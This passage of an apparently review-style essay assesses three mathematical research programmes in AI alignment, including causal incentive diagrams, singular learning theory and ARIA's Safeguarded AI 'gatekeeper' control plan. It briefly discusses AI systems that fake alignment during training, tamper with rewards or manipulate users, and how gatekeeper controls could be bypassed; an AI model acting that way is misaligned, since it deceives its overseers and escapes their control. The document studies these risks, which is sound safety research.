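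Everitt and colleagues describe a low score as unwillingness to use a capability. It could also mean that combining several skills is harder than using each alone, although they report that the scores measure something different from the decline in performance over long contexts. The score is a ratio of differences between averages, so it doesn't use the theory of causal diagrams.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, it collected the key in 17% of runs. Kenton and colleagues' definition is based on this kind of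 change in behaviour, which the model made without retraining.

The adaptation was incomplete. Without the door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves still took it towards the useless key. In another grid with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when there was no key. With about 100 pairs of runs, the difference in reaching the goal may be due to chance.

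Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activations. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks wrong on the real grid may therefore make sense on the model's map, and someone watching only the behaviour could mistake it for a lack of purpose. Probes alone don't establish that the model uses the map. The researchers also argue more broadly for looking inside models, because a system with the wrong goal might behave well whenever that served its goal.

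Describing an incentive to a model may not create one. In 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks, Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62), though a test of this size could miss a modest effect. Su argues that something is an incentive only if the agent's policy uses it. Changing the resources allocated to the models raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, but it cost 4.8 times as much, so the extra resources may explain the gain without any change in motivation.

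### Carey's assessment

Carey ends his thesis by judging causal models of incentives against his own aims. He thinks they have succeeded in organising safety problems. His main example is his co-written work on path-specific objectives, which showed that several separate remedies for reward tampering and manipulation were versions of one idea. He also credits the models with enabling further theory, including Ward's definition of deception. He thinks they have only partly succeeded in helping people design safe systems, because few researchers have tried to turn the concepts into practical experiments.

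To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, engineers need either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or a forecast of how users' preferences would develop naturally, and both can be hard to get. Carey notes that most leading systems don't use explicit causal models, and that user data can be expensive. Richens and Everitt's theorem gives some reason to hope that robust agents have learned the causal structure of their environment. But real systems aren't robust to every change, and whatever they have learned may be spread across millions of weights. Even if engineers could use this knowledge to redesign a system, the safer version might perform worse.

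The theorems don't show how strong an incentive is. Carey acknowledges that this is hard to measure because the definitions combine outcomes that can't occur together. For the recommender, we would need to know how often a person shown polarising posts would click if they held the opinions that neutral posts would have given them. No experiment can show the same person both sets of posts at the same moment. This limitation doesn't matter when a missing path rules out the incentive. To measure an incentive that exists, Carey thinks researchers will need either extra independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

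He recommends that future work start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for applications. For example, suppose we want AI systems to explain their decisions. We could use response incentives to identify which observations would change an optimal agent's decision, but we would still need to know how much each one matters and whether the system can explain itself.

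## The record of the research programmes

Carey's advice to start from a safety problem is hard to test, because nobody gave a comparable group of researchers the same money to work on the same problems without the borrowed mathematics. The three imports also aren't a fair sample of what alignment researchers have tried to borrow, since attempts that failed early left little record. We can still learn from their histories whether the founders delivered what they promised, whether they changed their aims, and whether people with no stake in the work adopted the tools.

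### The 2021 summit

In May 2021 the Topos Institute, a Berkeley research institute that focuses on category theory, hosted an online summit that featured both category theory and singular learning theory. The institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) describes a "hammer and nail situation", in which category theorists had tools for building abstractions and many people in AI safety felt they needed better ones. The category theorist David Spivak organised the summit with Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, and the Long Term Future Fund paid for it.

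The organisers asked Joseph Hirsh, also a category theorist, to write the report. His *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* calls the event very successful at bringing the two communities together, but describes their conversations less favourably. Often a safety researcher would propose a way to tackle a problem, and someone else, usually a category theorist, would question the concepts involved. In one exchange that Hirsh paraphrases, a safety researcher wanted to control AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and someone replied by asking whether a thermostat controls the room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat.

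Hirsh's sympathies were with the category theorists, which makes his criticism more credible. In most of the conversations he heard, they questioned a concept but never explicitly went on to offer a tool. He thought they could. Set theorists had escaped Russell's paradox by dropping the assumption that every description defines a set and stating which constructions they would allow, and something similar might work for truth or control. He saw this strategy in several lectures, including Garrabrant's on causality. He suggested a second summit, "Testing the Right Abstractions", to find out whether any of the abstractions were good enough for the job.

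### Singular learning theory

Gietelink Oldenziel (2021), in *Singular Information Geometry*, presented Watanabe's theory to the summit on 12 May. The slides cite a 2020 paper by Murfet, Wei and colleagues, so the application to deep learning had already begun. They describe the theory as a powerful framework for AI and suggest that very large networks generalise well because λ is usually much smaller than half the parameter count and existing training methods somehow approximate Bayesian prediction. They leave open whether similar error bounds hold when the Bayesian prediction is only approximate, and whether researchers can calculate λ for a large network, perhaps by combining results for its parts.

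Lau and colleagues' sampling estimator is now a practical substitute for that calculation, though it does not work by combining results for parts. There has been less progress on explaining how training relates to Bayesian prediction, and the account of that link is still vague.

A two-week summit on singular learning theory and alignment followed in June 2023, with a week of tutorials streamed from the Topos Institute. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, hoped that researchers could understand learning well enough to give AI systems desirable traits. Lin warned that this would not solve alignment on its own, but expected that significant progress would require radical breakthroughs in understanding what networks learn and how they learn it. Later that year, researchers working on the theory founded Timaeus, a non-profit that applies it to alignment.

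By 2025 the promise was more specific. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that every practical alignment technique is an ordinary training method with different data, so alignment consists of choosing the right data. The speaker wants a theory that can predict which internal structures a dataset will produce and distinguish an aligned model from one that only pretends to be aligned during training. The speaker concedes that Bayesian learning is an imperfect model of training, so researchers must check each prediction on networks trained in the usual way.

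The talk compares AI with steam engines to argue that engineers eventually need theory. After a boiler explosion in Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. An adequate theory of heat came decades later. The committee made useful recommendations without that theory, so the analogy also supports trying simpler tools first.

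Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, about three years after the 2023 summit, is the closest result so far to what was promised in the talk. But they already knew the two rules a network might learn, whereas designers worried about a deceptive model may not know what to look for.

Some people outside the alignment programme have used the theory. Drton and Plummer's sBIC draws only on Watanabe's statistics, not on anything alignment researchers added. Vaintrob is a more telling case because he uses the measurements but rejects the usual explanation of them.

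### Causal incentives

Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Tom Everitt of DeepMind founded a working group on causal models of incentives in late 2020. Its other members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto. The Future of Humanity Institute credits the group with four early papers, all accepted by major AI conferences or journals in 2021. Two were *Agent Incentives* and the analysis of reward tampering. A third studied how reinforcement learning algorithms learn when a user overrides their actions. The fourth extended influence diagrams to games and described PyCID, the group's software for working with the diagrams.

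The group produced results quickly, but the first papers on causal influence diagrams date from 2019, so we can't credit all of the early output to the group's formation. For single decisions, the group achieved the original aim of reading incentives systematically from a graph. Its progress on safe design has been slower, as Carey acknowledges.

Two other pairs of researchers (Benthall and Lujan; Ceriscioli and Mohan) have extended the theory. Their papers are better signs of independent interest than the group's own list. But this work is still theoretical and doesn't show whether engineers find the diagrams useful.

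### Safeguarded AI and its gatekeeper

The largest project linking category theory with AI safety is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. He had recorded a conversation for the 2021 summit with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, about where category theory might help with AI safety.

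ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps other AI systems within agreed limits for a particular task. Suppose the task is to balance an electricity grid. People and AI systems first write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. A powerful AI, kept isolated, then designs a controller and a certificate, a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model. The proof may be very hard to find, but it is much easier to check, and the controller is used only if the certificate passes. The guarantee applies to the model, so it could fail if the real grid behaves differently.

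Category theorists were to supply the language for the models, specifications and certificates. Engineers already use many kinds of diagram, including circuits, Petri nets and probabilistic graphs. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, explains that these are all diagrams in the categorical sense, so one language might be able to express and combine them. Nora Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple, compares the ambition to Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis for the database language SQL.

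There is some evidence for this kind of flexibility. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025), the mathematician John Baez reports that his work on combining open systems, which his team uses to model epidemics, helped inspire a theory that seemed likely to play a large part in the programme. Baez chose not to join. Matteo Capucci, one of the funded researchers, replied that the category theorists were mostly combining existing methods, and that the new part was doing all of it at once. He called the programme "next-gen control theory".

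Baez's comments the following year fit that description. In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, Moby-Dick (2026) asked category theorists about work on alignment. Baez pointed to Safeguarded AI but said it was "not exactly about 'AI alignment'". He explained that its purpose is to let people tell an AI exactly what they want and check that it does exactly that. The gatekeeper is meant to work without anyone knowing what the AI inside is trying to achieve, so even complete success would not show whether category theory can help us understand an agent's goals.

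### How the programme changed

ARIA had also planned to fund specialised AI systems that could use the new tools. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple says he cancelled the competition for this work shortly before applications closed. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the specialised systems went to the toolkit instead.

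The applications changed next. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams had begun work on safety guarantees for AI in practical settings. ARIA let these projects finish but cancelled the planned second round and turned to cybersecurity. It said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. This undermines the gatekeeper plan, because a gatekeeper can't stop an attacker who can get an equally powerful AI that has no gatekeeper. Ammann's thesis adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

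ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) also announced in April that Dalrymple had handed over leadership of the programme to Ammann after almost three years, and presented this as a normal result of fixed terms. He stayed on as technical adviser. In mid-October 2026 the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, listed Ammann as director. The version of 23 November lists neither her nor a successor, and gives no reason.

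According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams were supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of the languages. Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, listed nine ARIA-funded category theory projects. By late September 2026, ARIA marked six of them as active and three as closed, which may only mean that those three had finished.

The Topos Institute, whose new British branch was largely funded by ARIA, demonstrated CatColab, its software for building models, at a meeting of about 50 category theorists and software engineers in Bristol in August 2025. Another ARIA-funded team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. According to ARIA, its teams were still building and testing the toolkit in November 2026, about a year before the programme's planned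 end.

ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter. HACMS predates ARIA's toolkit, so if the new projects succeed, we would still need to know whether the same AI agents could have done as well with ordinary proof tools. Better tools also won't settle what to prove. Ammann warns in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system remains hard.

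### Comparing the three

| Import | Theorems | Software | Experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular learning theory | The central ones predate the import; later work adds bounds and exact cases | Sampling estimators of the LLC and susceptibilities | Many, mostly on small trained networks |
| Causal incentives | New results for finite systems, including complete graphical criteria | PyCID | A few, on simulated recommenders, small games and language models |
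| Category theory | Many restatements and some new results about abstraction | CatColab; ARIA's toolkit is unfinished | A simulated trading system; cybersecurity projects under way |

Causal incentives has the strongest record on theorems, since its main results are new and hold without an infinite limit. Singular learning theory has the strongest experimental record, though its most useful measurements rely more on sampling than on algebraic geometry. Category theory is harder to judge because its largest programme is unfinished and that programme's goals have already changed.

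The research groups' papers and announcements can't establish whether AI developers have adopted these tools. Everitt worked at DeepMind when he co-founded the causal incentives group, which shows that a developer employed someone to do this research, but not that its engineers use the diagrams. Good evidence of adoption would be a developer's own safety report describing a decision that depended on one of these tools.

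ARIA hopes that developers will use its toolkit. Dalrymple said in the 2025 interview that AI companies want difficult new tasks for training their models, and that proof-checking tools could supply them. He expected these tasks to be harder to cheat on because a proof must cover every case, not just those in a test. But a company that used the toolkit this way would be training a more capable model, which it could still release without a gatekeeper.

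An AI company can also embrace a theory without helping alignment. According to Baez, the start-up Symbolica raised a further $30 million after its researchers proposed a categorical theory of neural network architectures. It hired several category theorists, but they kept disagreeing with the founder about the company's direction, and he dismissed some of them.
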